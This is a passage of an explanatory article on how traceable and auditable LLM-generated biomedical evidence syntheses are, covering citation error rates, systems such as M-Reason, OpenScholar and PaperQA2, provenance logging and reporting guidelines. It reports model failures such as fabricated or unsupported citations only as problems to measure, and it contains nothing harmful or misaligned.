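# Auditability and Source Traceability of LLM-Generated Evidence Syntheses in Biomedical Research

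## What it means to trace a conclusion to its source

An evidence synthesis is a report that gathers the studies on one question and draws conclusions from them as a whole. Doctors, health agencies and the panels that write treatment guidelines depend on these reports because a single study seldom settles a medical question and nobody has time to read every study. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write evidence syntheses too. Given a question, a model can search the biomedical literature, summarise the results and attach a source to each conclusion within minutes. The source lets a reader check the conclusion, but the link between the two can break in several places.

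### How researchers make a systematic review

The strictest kind of evidence synthesis is the systematic review. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), the standard checklist for reporting such reviews, defines it as a review that uses "explicit, systematic methods" to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. Before searching, the reviewers write a protocol that fixes the question and the rules for including studies. They then search several databases and record the exact search terms and dates.

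Most of what a search returns is irrelevant, so selection comes next. Baethge and Jergas (2025) screened 5,094 database records for *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, read 52 reports in full and kept 18. Two people usually select studies independently. According to *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), a single reviewer screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

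The reviewers extract data such as the number of patients, the dose and the outcomes from each included study. They also assess each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Finally, they combine the findings in words or by meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Authors who follow the PRISMA checklist report all of these steps. They also name the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and explain why.

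Medicine has done harm by skipping this work. Until the early 1990s, parents were advised to put babies to sleep on their front. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert et al., 2005) pooled the old studies and found that the evidence available by 1970 already put the odds of sudden infant death almost three times higher for front sleeping than for back sleeping (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The wide interval means the size of the risk was very uncertain, though its direction was fairly clear. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a systematic review at that time might have prevented at least 50,000 infant deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia (quoted in *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*). *Accumulating Research* describes a 1992 comparison of textbook advice on heart attacks with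 the accumulated trial results, which showed that the textbooks had overlooked strong evidence that some treatments helped patients and others killed them.

Guideline writers now rely heavily on systematic reviews. Dozens of them underlie the World Health Organization's guidance on breastfeeding and malaria, as Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) note in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, the largest network producing these reviews. A full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published, and this delay is much of the reason people want to automate the work.

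### What a language model does when it writes one

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one partly at random. A model that has no documents writes from patterns it absorbed in training. It generates references the same way it generates prose, and some of them name papers that do not exist.

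The random choice also makes the work harder to check later, because the same instruction can yield different text on different runs. Companies also keep updating their models. Even the person who requested a literature review may therefore be unable to regenerate it, as Fu and Schneider point out in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications* (2025).

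Most serious systems use retrieval-augmented generation instead. A program fetches documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to write from them and cite them. In *Biomedical reasoning in action*, Wysocki, Wysocka and colleagues (2025) present M-Reason, a cancer research system that works from supplied evidence in this way, and promise "complete traceability from source evidence to final conclusions".

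Retrieval makes a cited paper much more likely to exist, but it does less to ensure that the paper agrees with the claim. Search programs commonly convert texts into lists of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, observe that a claim such as "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will pull in papers that mention X and Y, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. They regard this as the root cause of mismatched citations. That seems too strong, because the model still receives the text of the passage and may well report a negative result correctly, although the search step does not ensure that it will.

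Biomedical reports usually identify their sources by PMID or DOI. A PMID is the number that PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers, gives each record. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a string that a publisher registers for a document and that still leads to the document if its web page moves. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, by Jergas and Baethge (2015), has the PMID 26528420 and the DOI 10.7717/peerj.1364. Because PMIDs are plain numbers, changing one digit will often produce the PMID of another real paper, so an identifier that opens a paper may still be the wrong one.

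Cochrane and three sister organisations, which set the standards for systematic reviews, accept AI in the syntheses they publish, provided that people oversee it and authors report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements. Flemyng and colleagues state that authors remain responsible for the result. Authors therefore need a way to check what the model wrote.

### Traceability and auditability

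A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. Traceability is the property that a reader can get from each claim to the exact source material given for it. The system SCEPTER, described in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), enforces it as a chain:

recommendation ← claim ← publication

Every recommendation must trace back to at least one claim extracted from the literature, and every claim to at least one publication, whose PMID stays attached to the claim through each stage of processing. The system discards recommendations that lack such a chain. If the chain ends at a whole paper, the reader must still search that paper for the supporting passage. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) sets stricter requirements for literature evidence: the citation, a persistent identifier, the retrieved passage, the version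 of the publication and the date of retrieval. Version and date matter because authors revise preprints and journals correct or retract articles.

An answer can be fully traceable and still be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that fills in tables from clinical trial reports. Every value it accepts has a page number and a supporting quotation, so coverage is 100%. Its accuracy is 91.70%, so about one table entry in twelve is wrong. The page numbers and quotations still help a reviewer find the errors quickly.

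Auditability is broader than source traceability. It means that an outsider can use the report and its records to check both the claims and the steps that led to them. For a systematic review, those steps include the search and the exclusions, and *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* calls for reporting full enough that others could replicate or update the review. A report could link every sentence to a passage without showing how the model found the cited papers or what else it found.

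Rasheed and colleagues add a condition about cost. On their definition a research system is auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using the output, the cited sources and a structured record of how the two connect. Taken literally this is an odd test, since a model may need only minutes to write a report and no careful human check will be much cheaper than that. It makes better sense as a comparison with doing the research by hand, which is how they apply it to their main example. They propose four measurements:

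- provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to a source;
- provenance soundness, the share of claim–source pairs in which the source actually supports the claim;
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses;
- audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Only coverage measures traceability. Activity logs do not fill gaps in coverage, because they list the queries a system ran and the papers it fetched but not which passage was meant to support which claim.

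Missing records may be a more common problem than demonstrable errors. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and sorted their claims into supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch with the evidence) and unverifiable. Their counts for three existing systems add up to 59 claims about prior work, of which six were confirmed mismatches and 34 were unverifiable within the time allotted to the audit. An unverifiable claim may be true, but the reader has no way of knowing. The team's own system, built to keep records of the evidence behind its claims, had one mismatch and 12 unverifiable claims out of 103. The numbers are small, the field is not medicine, and the developers were comparing their own system with its rivals.

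### Six questions to ask of a cited conclusion

"Is this properly sourced?" bundles together several questions that need different checks.

1. Does the source exist, and does the reference identify it correctly? A reference to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference. If its identifier or details belong to a different real paper, it is a misidentified reference.
2. Does the source support the claim? A citation to a real source that does not say what the claim says is an unsupported citation.
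3. Did the model use the source? Source use means that the cited passage influenced what the model wrote.
4. Does the combined conclusion follow from the studies taken together?
5. Is relevant evidence missing? Evidence that bears on the question and that the report does not mention is an omission.
6. Is the source itself sound?

Suppose a report states that "drug D cut relapse by 30% in adults at 12 months" and cites a trial. The trial did find a 30% reduction, but only in patients with severe disease and only at 6 months. The citation leads to a real trial and the figure matches, but the trial does not support the claim as written.

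The PMID opens the right trial, and the title, authors and year all match, which a program could confirm in a second. However, the paper does not support the claim. The claim reports the drug, the outcome and the size of the effect correctly, but gets the population and the time wrong. The error is easy to miss because anyone skimming the abstract for "relapse" and "30%" will find both. Wang and colleagues' example of a mismatch between a claim and its source follows the same pattern, with evidence from a restricted condition presented as if it held more broadly.

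It is harder to tell whether the model used the trial. The results may have been in its input, and it dropped the qualifications. Or the 30% may have come from its training text, perhaps a news story about the drug, with the trial attached afterwards because the topic fitted. The sentence is identical in both cases, but the difference matters when someone tries to correct the report, because supplying a corrected version of the trial will not fix a claim that never depended on it. One can alter the passage, run the model again and see whether the claim changes, though some of the change will be ordinary variation between runs.

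Suppose an editor fixes the sentence, and the report then concludes that drug D prevents relapse in adults for a year. It cites three trials, all accurately. One is the trial of severe patients at 6 months. Another followed adults for a year but measured symptoms, not relapse. The third measured relapse at 12 months, but in adolescents. The conclusion does not follow from these trials, because none of them measured relapse in adults over a year.

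The report may also omit two larger trials in which drug D made no difference at 12 months. Checking the report's references would not reveal the omission, so the auditor has to repeat the search, or at least see how the model conducted it.

The trial itself can also be misleading. Its investigators might have looked at 20 subgroups after the data were in and reported the one that stood out. If the drug had no effect and the subgroups were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report could then quote the subgroup result word for word and still mislead its readers. Baethge and Jergas make the general point in their review of citation errors that a correct quotation of invalid work passes on a compromised fact.

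### How often human authors get citations wrong

People also make these mistakes, and researchers have spent forty years measuring how often cited sources fail to support the statements that cite them. They separate citation errors, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, where the source does not support the statement. "Quotation" here means any statement with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. A major quotation error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early case, authors claimed that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error does not undermine the point being made, as when authors wrote of 42 patients but their source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

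Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies in 2015 and estimated that 25.4% of references in medical journal articles contained a quotation error and 11.9% contained a major one. In their 2025 update, which covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, they estimated that 16.9% of quotations contained an error (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0) and 8.0% contained a major one (6.4 to 10.0).

The drop in the error rate from a quarter to a sixth comes almost entirely from dividing errors by quotations instead of references. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so a paper with 100 references would have about 156 quotations. If 25 of those quotations were wrong, the error rate would be 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. The older review mostly counted errors per reference. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated its 28 studies per quotation, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend over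 time. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

Even the 16.9% figure is uncertain. The reviewers had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies, and the error rate in those was 12.7%, against 21.5% in the others. They think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high. A new study of the same kind could plausibly report anything from 5% to 46%. Raters generally agree well about what counts as an error, but agreement was poor in one study that looked at minor errors separately. The figure for major errors is probably the more reliable of the two. The claim about drug D would most likely count as a major error, since it gives a result for patients and a time at which the trial found none, though a lenient rater might judge otherwise because the percentage is correct.

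Some of these errors cause harm. Fu and Schneider cite research suggesting that inaccurate citations of a letter published in a medical journal in 1980 may have contributed to the US opioid crisis.

The human figures are a limited baseline for language models because they measure little beyond whether a source supports the claim. The 2015 review excluded untraceable references, so it does not measure fabrication, and neither review measured omissions. Most of the quotations came from original research articles and few from review articles, so the error rate in human-written evidence syntheses could differ. The 16.9% total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review instead of the original study, which many tests of language models would not count as errors. The 8.0% figure is the fairer human comparison for a test that counts only claims the source does not support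 at all.

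## How a structured report links conclusions to evidence

A chatbot that answers a medical question with a list of references doesn't show the reader how it arrived at either the answer or the references. Systems for evidence synthesis usually divide the work into steps such as search, selection, writing and review, and save each step's output. An auditor can then look for the step where a claim stopped matching its evidence. How much this helps depends on which steps a program enforces and which ones a language model is only instructed to follow.

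M-Reason, the cancer research system whose developers promise complete traceability, is a good first case because they describe each of its components.

### M-Reason step by step

The user gives M-Reason a research question, some context and a list of genes, such as those that stood out in an earlier analysis of tumour samples. M-Reason then runs three modules in parallel. One fetches entries on those genes from CIViC, a database of what particular mutations mean for the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. Another searches PharmGKB, which covers how genetic differences affect people's response to drugs. The third uses g:Profiler to test whether the list contains more genes from a particular biological pathway than expected by chance.

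CIViC and PharmGKB hold summaries that human curators wrote from papers, and g:Profiler returns the result of a calculation. None of the three supplies the text of research papers. Wysocki and colleagues plan to add PubMed. For now, a reader who traces a claim in an M-Reason report reaches a database entry and has to follow that entry's reference to find the study.

Inside each module, two agents take turns. Each agent is a language model with one job and a fixed set of instructions, called its prompt. BioExpert receives the question, the context and the retrieved evidence, and writes an analysis that explains why each piece of evidence is relevant, draws conclusions and cites its sources. The Evaluator receives the same material along with the analysis. Its reply must begin with "APPROVED" or "NOT APPROVED", and a rejection must list what to fix. After a rejection, BioExpert receives its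 earlier analysis and the list of faults, and writes a revision.

The loop stops when the Evaluator approves the analysis or after a set maximum number of rounds, so an analysis can leave the loop without approval. Wysocki and colleagues do not say whether the final report marks such cases.

Next, a program merges the three analyses and passes them to the Report Composer, another agent. It writes a report with four sections: potential novel biomarkers, implications, well-known interactions and conclusions. Three reviewing agents then assess each draft independently:

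- the Content Validator checks that all sections and citations are present and that nothing comes from outside the supplied evidence;
- the Critical Reviewer looks for bias, unsupported claims and other ways to read the evidence;
- the Relevance Validator checks that the report answers the question and sorts findings correctly into novel and well-known.

If any of the three objects, the composer receives all their comments and writes a new draft. The system completes the report only after all three approve the same version.

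Every stage passes on its output as JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. A finding and its source can be stored in separate fields, so a program can extract every source without interpreting prose. When the run ends, the user can download the report as a PDF and inspect the logs, prompts and intermediate drafts from every round.

### What the code enforces and what the prompts request

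Ordinary Python programs, which Wysocki and colleagues call orchestrators, start the agents in the right order and never call a language model themselves. They behave the same way every time. An instruction in a prompt is weaker, because the model will usually follow it but may not. The division in M-Reason, as far as the published description allows one to draw it, looks like this:

| Stage | Code enforces | A prompt requests |
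|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A separate source for each module | Selection of the entries that matter |
| BioExpert and Evaluator | Order of work, return of feedback, maximum number of rounds | Citations, no outside information, a fair verdict |
| Report Composer | Merging of the three analyses | Four sections, citations, use of supplied evidence only |
| Final review | Completion only after three approvals | What each reviewer looks for, and how strictly |
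| Records | Saving of logs, prompts and drafts | Nothing |

Wysocki and colleagues do not specify whether a program enforces the JSON format by rejecting badly formed output or the prompt only asks for that format.

Everything that ties a claim to its evidence is in the right-hand column. The code guarantees that three reviewers approved the report, but language models judge whether a cited entry supports the sentence next to it. A short program could take over part of this work by comparing the identifiers in the report with those in the retrieved evidence and rejecting any that do not match, much as SCEPTER discards recommendations without a complete chain. It would catch an invented entry number, but not a real entry that fails to support the claim. Wysocki and colleagues describe no such check, though they note that deterministic code gives more confidence, with some loss of speed and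 flexibility.

### What the evaluation of M-Reason measured

M-Reason's developers tested its speed and consistency on four lists of 13, 28, 52 and 82 genes, each containing all the genes in the shorter ones. The evidence grew from 1,656 words for the shortest list to 81,627 for the longest. They report that M-Reason kept all the critical findings as the lists grew. They also ran each list five times with the same question and context, and human experts and a language model confirmed that the same genes appeared as novel or well-known each time.

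M-Reason wrote its report on the largest list about 135 times faster than a person could read the evidence. Reading 81,627 words at the assumed 200 words per minute takes about 6 hours 50 minutes, which implies that the report took around three minutes. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to analyse the evidence, which favours the human, and the time a person needs to check the report. If the report made 40 cited claims and an expert spent two minutes checking each, the total would be 83 minutes. For someone who has to vouch for the result, the relevant advantage would then be about fivefold, which is still a large saving.

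Wysocki and colleagues did not count how many claims carried a citation, how many citations led to the right entry, or how many entries supported the claim. The promise of complete traceability therefore rests on the system's design. It may well hold in practice, since the system prompts for a citation at every stage and repeatedly checks for one, but the tests do not show that it does. Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a small number of test cases and a single model, GPT-4.1-mini.

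### Reviewers that run on the same model

M-Reason uses one model throughout, so its reviewers may repeat the mistakes made in writing the report and miss the same unsupported claims as each other. For example, a model that wrongly takes a result in lung cancer to apply to all cancers may do so again when it reviews the sentence. If three reviewers each missed 30% of unsupported claims and made their mistakes independently, all three would miss only 2.7% (0.3³). If they always missed the same claims, all three would miss 30%. Copies of one model given the same evidence probably fall between these extremes, but nobody has measured where for M-Reason.

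Models may also grade their own writing leniently. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this self-preference among the known faults of models as graders, along with sensitivity to irrelevant features such as length.

M-Reason's reviewers have different prompts, which probably helps, since a model told to look for unsupported claims will detect some that it let through while writing. But the three approvals therefore cover different checks, and only the Content Validator and the Critical Reviewer are instructed to compare claims with evidence. They seem to compare the draft with the merged analyses that the BioExpert agents wrote, not with the original database entries. If so, they can't detect at the final review that BioExpert dropped a qualification, such as "only in patients who had already received chemotherapy".

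The developers did not run M-Reason without its reviewers, so their results cannot show what the reviewers contribute. Another system's developers did run that kind of comparison.

### OpenScholar and its self-checks

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions from 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks. For each question, the system fetches the 100 closest blocks and adds results from an academic search engine and a web search. A second program then scores each passage together with the question, which is slower but more accurate than comparing stored numbers. For questions that need several papers, the ten highest-scoring passages go to the model that writes the answer.

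The model drafts an answer in which a marker after each claim points to a passage. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that results on some topic are missing, and revises the draft after each comment, running a new search if needed. Finally, the same model checks the citations and, where a claim lacks adequate support, adds a citation to one of the retrieved passages.

Asai and colleagues score the result by citation F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their citations support. Precision is the share of citations that support their statement and add something to it. With recall R and precision P,

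F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a system has to do well on both. A system with a precision of 90% and a recall of 30% scores only 45%.

They removed one component at a time and measured citation F1 on 100 computer science questions, both with GPT-4o as the writing model and with a small model of eight billion parameters that they had trained for the task:

| Version | GPT-4o | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
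| Full system | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Without comments and revision | 31.0 | 50.2 |
| Without the final citation check | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Without the second scoring of passages | 22.9 | 28.2 |

Having GPT-4o check its own work raised its score by about nine points at each of the two stages. Self-checking did little for the small model. Dropping that model's comments raised its score by two points, but this may be noise because each figure is a single score on 100 questions with no margin of error. Scoring the passages a second time helped both models far more, so starting from better passages seems to help more than reviewing the draft again.

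Some of the final check's benefit may come from adding missing citations, which raises recall, rather than from catching false ones. Repeated editing can also make the text worse or more repetitive. When Asai and colleagues used the system to produce training examples, a language model rated the first draft above the final one about 20% of the time for this reason.

On biomedical questions, three versions of OpenScholar reached a citation F1 between 50.8 and 55.9, compared with 0.2 for GPT-4o without retrieval. The scores probably understate citation quality because the test treats each sentence separately. A sentence without its own citation counts as unsupported even if the citation in the next sentence covers it.

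Experts nevertheless preferred the GPT-4o version's answers to those written by human experts in 70% of comparisons. Asai and colleagues examined 59 of the experts' explanations for their choices and found that 9% named citations as a key factor, while 29% named coverage. Expert preference is therefore weak evidence that an answer's citations support its claims. The scores given here come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature* has since accepted the OpenScholar paper, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement by Ai2, which built the system with the University of Washington.

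### PaperQA2 and the extra link in its chain

M-Reason follows a fixed sequence, whereas PaperQA2 lets the model choose its next step. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) built PaperQA2 for questions in biology and describe it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. The model can search for papers by keyword, gather evidence from them, follow references to and from papers it has already found, or write an answer. If a search turns up little, it can change the keywords and try again. PaperQA2 was significantly more accurate than a version with a fixed sequence, which Skarlinski and colleagues attribute to the agent's ability to revise its searches.

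This freedom makes a log more necessary. An auditor can work out what happened in a fixed sequence from the program, but can tell only from the log how many times an agent searched and with which words.

PaperQA2 also adds a link that the finished text does not show. When it gathers evidence, a model summarises each promising passage in the light of the question and scores its relevance. The answer-writing step receives these summaries, not the passages. The chain is therefore

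claim ← summary ← passage ← paper

and an error can enter at the summary. A reader who compares the claim with the paper will find the mismatch but will not know which step caused it, unless the record includes the summary. For someone repairing the system, this is the more useful thing to know.

Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles on 240 human genes. Experts then assessed whether citations supported 375 statements taken from these articles and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which source each statement came from. Of the valid PaperQA2 statements, 83.0% had a citation that supported them, 13.5% had one that did not, and 3.5% had none. The corresponding figures for Wikipedia were 61.5%, 24.9% and 13.6%. Among cited statements only, 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's were supported.

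The remaining 13.9% falls between the rates of major quotation errors (8.0%) and all quotation errors (16.9%) in medical journals, though gene summaries and journal articles are different kinds of writing. Of the 23 unsupported statements, 12 contradicted or overstated their source or had no basis in it, and one was trivial. The information in the other ten probably came from another source in the article, so the error was in the citation, which a reader can correct without changing the claim.

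When Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 on their own biomedical questions, it scored 56.7, slightly above every version of OpenScholar, although the OpenScholar versions did better on some measures of correctness. PaperQA2's scores of 86.1 and 56.7 differ because the tests differed. The 86.1 is precision, as judged by experts, on short statements about genes. The 56.7 combines precision and recall, as scored by an automatic judge, on longer answers. Asai and colleagues also could not give PaperQA2 access to paywalled papers. Goo and colleagues add that neither team tested the reliability of its own checking method. Comparing the two published scores would give a buyer almost no indication of which system cites better.

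### Attaching citations while writing or afterwards

All three systems so far prompt the model to cite as it writes. A system can instead let the model write first and then search for a source to match each statement. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on yes-or-no medical questions that also required an explanation, using PubMed as the library.

To cite while writing, their program retrieved documents for the question and told the model to answer from them with citations. To cite afterwards, it had the model answer from memory, then searched PubMed again for every statement and had the model choose among the results. Their own method, MedCite, does both. It takes the answer and citations from the first approach, runs a further search for each statement and merges the two sets of citations. With GPT-4o as the model, the results in per cent were:

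| | Correct answers, BioASQ | Recall | Precision | Correct answers, PubMedQA | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | 92.6 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 75.6 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Afterwards | 87.7 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 75.9 | 82.4 |
| Both (MedCite) | 92.6 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 89.4 |

BioASQ and PubMedQA are standard sets of biomedical questions. Recall here means that the citations together support the whole statement. Precision counts a citation if it supports at least part of the statement. A language model judged both.

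On PubMedQA, the model that answered from memory was right only half the time, but the search found documents that fully supported three quarters of its statements. Wang, Tan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama 3. When it answered from memory, its answers were less often correct but its citations scored higher than when it wrote from retrieved documents. They explain that citation scores measure whether a source supports a statement, and a source can support an irrelevant statement. A model writing from memory probably also produces more textbook statements, such as one in their study that peptides are short chains of amino acids, and support for these is easy to find.

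The comparison does not isolate the timing of the citation, because the model that cited afterwards also had no documents while writing. The missing documents, not the later matching, explain its wrong answers. MedCite separates the two effects better because its answers are identical to those of the first approach and only the citations differ. The second search raised recall on BioASQ from 53.9% to 84.9%.

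Adding citations after the model has finished writing helps readers verify a statement but makes it harder for an auditor to tell where the statement came from. A document found at that stage cannot have influenced the sentence it supports, though a reader may assume it did. MedCite merges these documents with the ones the model had while writing and removes duplicates, so the final list does not distinguish between the two sets. The problem is milder in OpenScholar, because the citations inserted in its last step point to passages that were at least in the model's input. A label recording when the program attached each citation would resolve the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

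Searching for support after a statement is written can also hide contradictory evidence. The program uses the statement as the query and keeps the documents that best support it. If the search also returns a trial that found the opposite, the program drops it, and the reader sees only the supporting paper.

The search method matters too. For a sentence about chlorotoxin, semantic search returned a paper about calitoxin. Both are toxins with similar descriptions, but the paper was no use as a source. With Llama 3, keyword search had a recall of 77.5%, compared with 65.9% for semantic search. Keyword search followed by semantic ranking did marginally better than keyword search alone.

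### What a record of the run must contain

An outsider can retrace a run only if someone saved the right things at the time. The minimum is:

- every search string, the database or index it went to, and the date;
- the documents that came back, in the version the model received;
- the documents or passages that the system then dropped, with the reason or the score;
- the full prompts, including the standing instructions for each agent;
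- the exact model version and its settings;
- every draft and every later edit, with the name of the program or person responsible.

A report needs to record more than its search strings, because the collections being searched change. Asai and colleagues evaluated OpenScholar on a version of their library that ended in January 2023, although they had since built one that ran to October 2024. The same question would retrieve different papers from each. OpenScholar also takes the most cited results from an academic search engine, and citation counts change from week to week. If the report records only the query, an auditor who repeats it next year will get a different list and will not know whether the system overlooked a paper or could not have retrieved it.

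The dropped documents take up the most space and matter most to anyone looking for omissions. OpenScholar can gather up to a thousand passages for a question and keep only ten. A list of the rejected passages with their relevance scores is the nearest equivalent to a systematic review's list of excluded studies. A score explains less than a reason such as "wrong patient group", but it shows that the passage was available and how close it came to being kept.

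A product name such as GPT-4o does not identify the exact model, because versions sold under the same name could answer the same prompt differently. Asai and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, and Wang, Tan and colleagues used the one dated 6 August. When a company withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can run it again. The small OpenScholar model avoids this problem because its developers published the model itself along with the library and the code.

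M-Reason saves more than most systems. Its logs, prompts and intermediate drafts cover much of the list, and an auditor could use them to find the round in which a claim first appeared and whether the Evaluator objected to it. Wysocki and colleagues do not mention recording which release of CIViC or PharmGKB a run used. The logs end when the user downloads the PDF, so if a colleague later changes "may predict response" to "predicts response", the circulated report will make a stronger claim than the logged version.

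Lists like this are easier to use if programs can read them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for the purpose in 2013, called PROV, short for provenance. It describes the history of any object with three kinds of element. Entities are things such as a passage, a draft or a claim. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as a search or a round of revision. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Named relations connect them. For one claim about drug D, the imaginary treatment from the example of the relapse trial, a record might read:

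```
drafting step   used                passage from the trial
claim           wasGeneratedBy      drafting step
drafting step   wasAssociatedWith   model, dated version
claim           wasDerivedFrom      passage from the trial
```

A program can log the first three lines automatically, since it sends the input, receives the output and calls the model. Someone has to assert the fourth, because under the PROV rules, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being derived from the first. Likewise, when a language model has ten passages in its input, the log shows that a passage was there but not that a claim depends on it. A system that writes "wasDerivedFrom" for each citation records the model's own account of its sources in a formal notation, which does not make the account more reliable.

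PROV also has relations for revisions, quotations and primary sources. With these, a record could show whether a sentence was copied from a paper, like the quotations that systems such as EviSearch store with each value, or written by a model. It could also show whether a cited review is the original source of a finding.

### How much repeat runs vary

A complete record lets an outsider retrace one run, but a second run could still reach a different conclusion. If it did, even a perfect record of the first run would be less reassuring.

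Much of the variation comes from temperature (T), a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the program picks a token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, the model's own probabilities apply. At the 0.7 that OpenScholar uses, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, so the output varies less but is still random. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the top token. Even then, small differences in how a company's servers carry out the arithmetic can change which token is picked when the scores are close, and a single different word can change the rest of the text.

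Wysocki and colleagues report that M-Reason highlighted the same genes in all five runs on each of four gene lists. This is encouraging because consistency in the genes highlighted probably matters most to its users. However, they give no figures for agreement and do not report whether the runs made the same claims about those genes or cited the same entries for them. M-Reason also follows a fixed sequence, which its developers say makes it more predictable and reproducible.

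Skarlinski and colleagues ran PaperQA2 three times on 248 multiple-choice questions about the literature. It answered 66.0% correctly and declined to answer 21.9%, with standard deviations between runs of 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points respectively. These totals are very stable, but answers to individual questions may still change from run to run. Two runs that each fail to answer 34% of the questions correctly could in principle fail on entirely different ones, and their results would then differ on 68% of the questions. The true figure is surely much lower, since hard questions tend to stay hard, but it cannot be calculated from the standard deviation.

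Auditors could compare repeated runs claim by claim and source by source. If one run cites papers A, B, C and D and the next cites A, B, E and F, they share two of six papers (33%), even if both conclude that a drug works. This could mean that the evidence is plentiful and any selection of it supports the same conclusion, or that the model generated its conclusion first and then cited whatever sources were available. The M-Reason, OpenScholar and PaperQA2 papers did not report such a comparison.

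### What the reporting guidelines ask for

The PRISMA 2020 checklist covers much of the record, including the search terms and dates. Its items on selecting studies, collecting data and assessing bias also include details of any automation tools. The accompanying flow diagram has a line for records that such tools marked as ineligible before screening. But PRISMA 2020 appeared before ChatGPT, and the checklist has no item for prompts or model versions.

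The Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) guidance fills much of that gap. More than 30 authors from organisations around the world wrote it, and *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, outlines its history. The first version came out in September 2024 as a single paper. The second followed in summer 2025 as three papers, covering general recommendations, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. The authors have since updated it twice and submitted it to a journal.

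Cochrane and its three sister organisations based their position statement on version 2.1. Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to report each AI tool's name, version, dates of use, purpose and limitations, the stages it affected, the evidence that it suits the task, and any interests they have in it. Authors should also describe how they verified the output and, where "possible and practical", publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. This applies when AI is used for judgements, such as which studies to include or how strong the evidence is, but generally not when it is used to correct spelling or grammar.

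The statement includes a template paragraph for protocols. The newer template that Thomas and Hair present adds a line on human oversight, in which authors state what they did to "review, verify, or override" the AI's output. This brings the guidance closer to recording edits, but a general statement in the methods section still gives much less detail than a list of changes.

RAISE also helps authors decide whether to use a tool. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz list questions about a tool's purpose, training data, validation, required skills and terms of use, including whether the model version and prompts are on record. Authors should consider not proceeding if they cannot monitor or audit the outputs, if no published validation covers a relevant context, or if the performance claims rest only on the developer's own tests. M-Reason would do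 well on auditability but badly on independent testing. Most research systems would also do badly on independent testing, since their developers are usually the first to test them and often the only ones. The guidance doesn't specify how well a tool must perform because, as Flemyng and Lenkewitz note, the field has no agreed threshold.

The items that Flemyng and colleagues list apply to the review as a whole. An author can comply in full by naming the model, publishing the prompts and describing the checks, without citing a source passage for any individual claim. If people did the reading, the review can manage without these passages because the authors can check their notes when someone questions a sentence. If a model wrote the sentence, they can check only the records the system saved.

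## Whether the cited paper exists and is correctly identified

An auditor can check whether a cited paper exists by looking up the reference in a public database, without any record of the run. A program can do most of the checking. Models that write from memory still fabricate many references, while models that can search the web seldom do but often attach the wrong identifier.

### Why invented references look real

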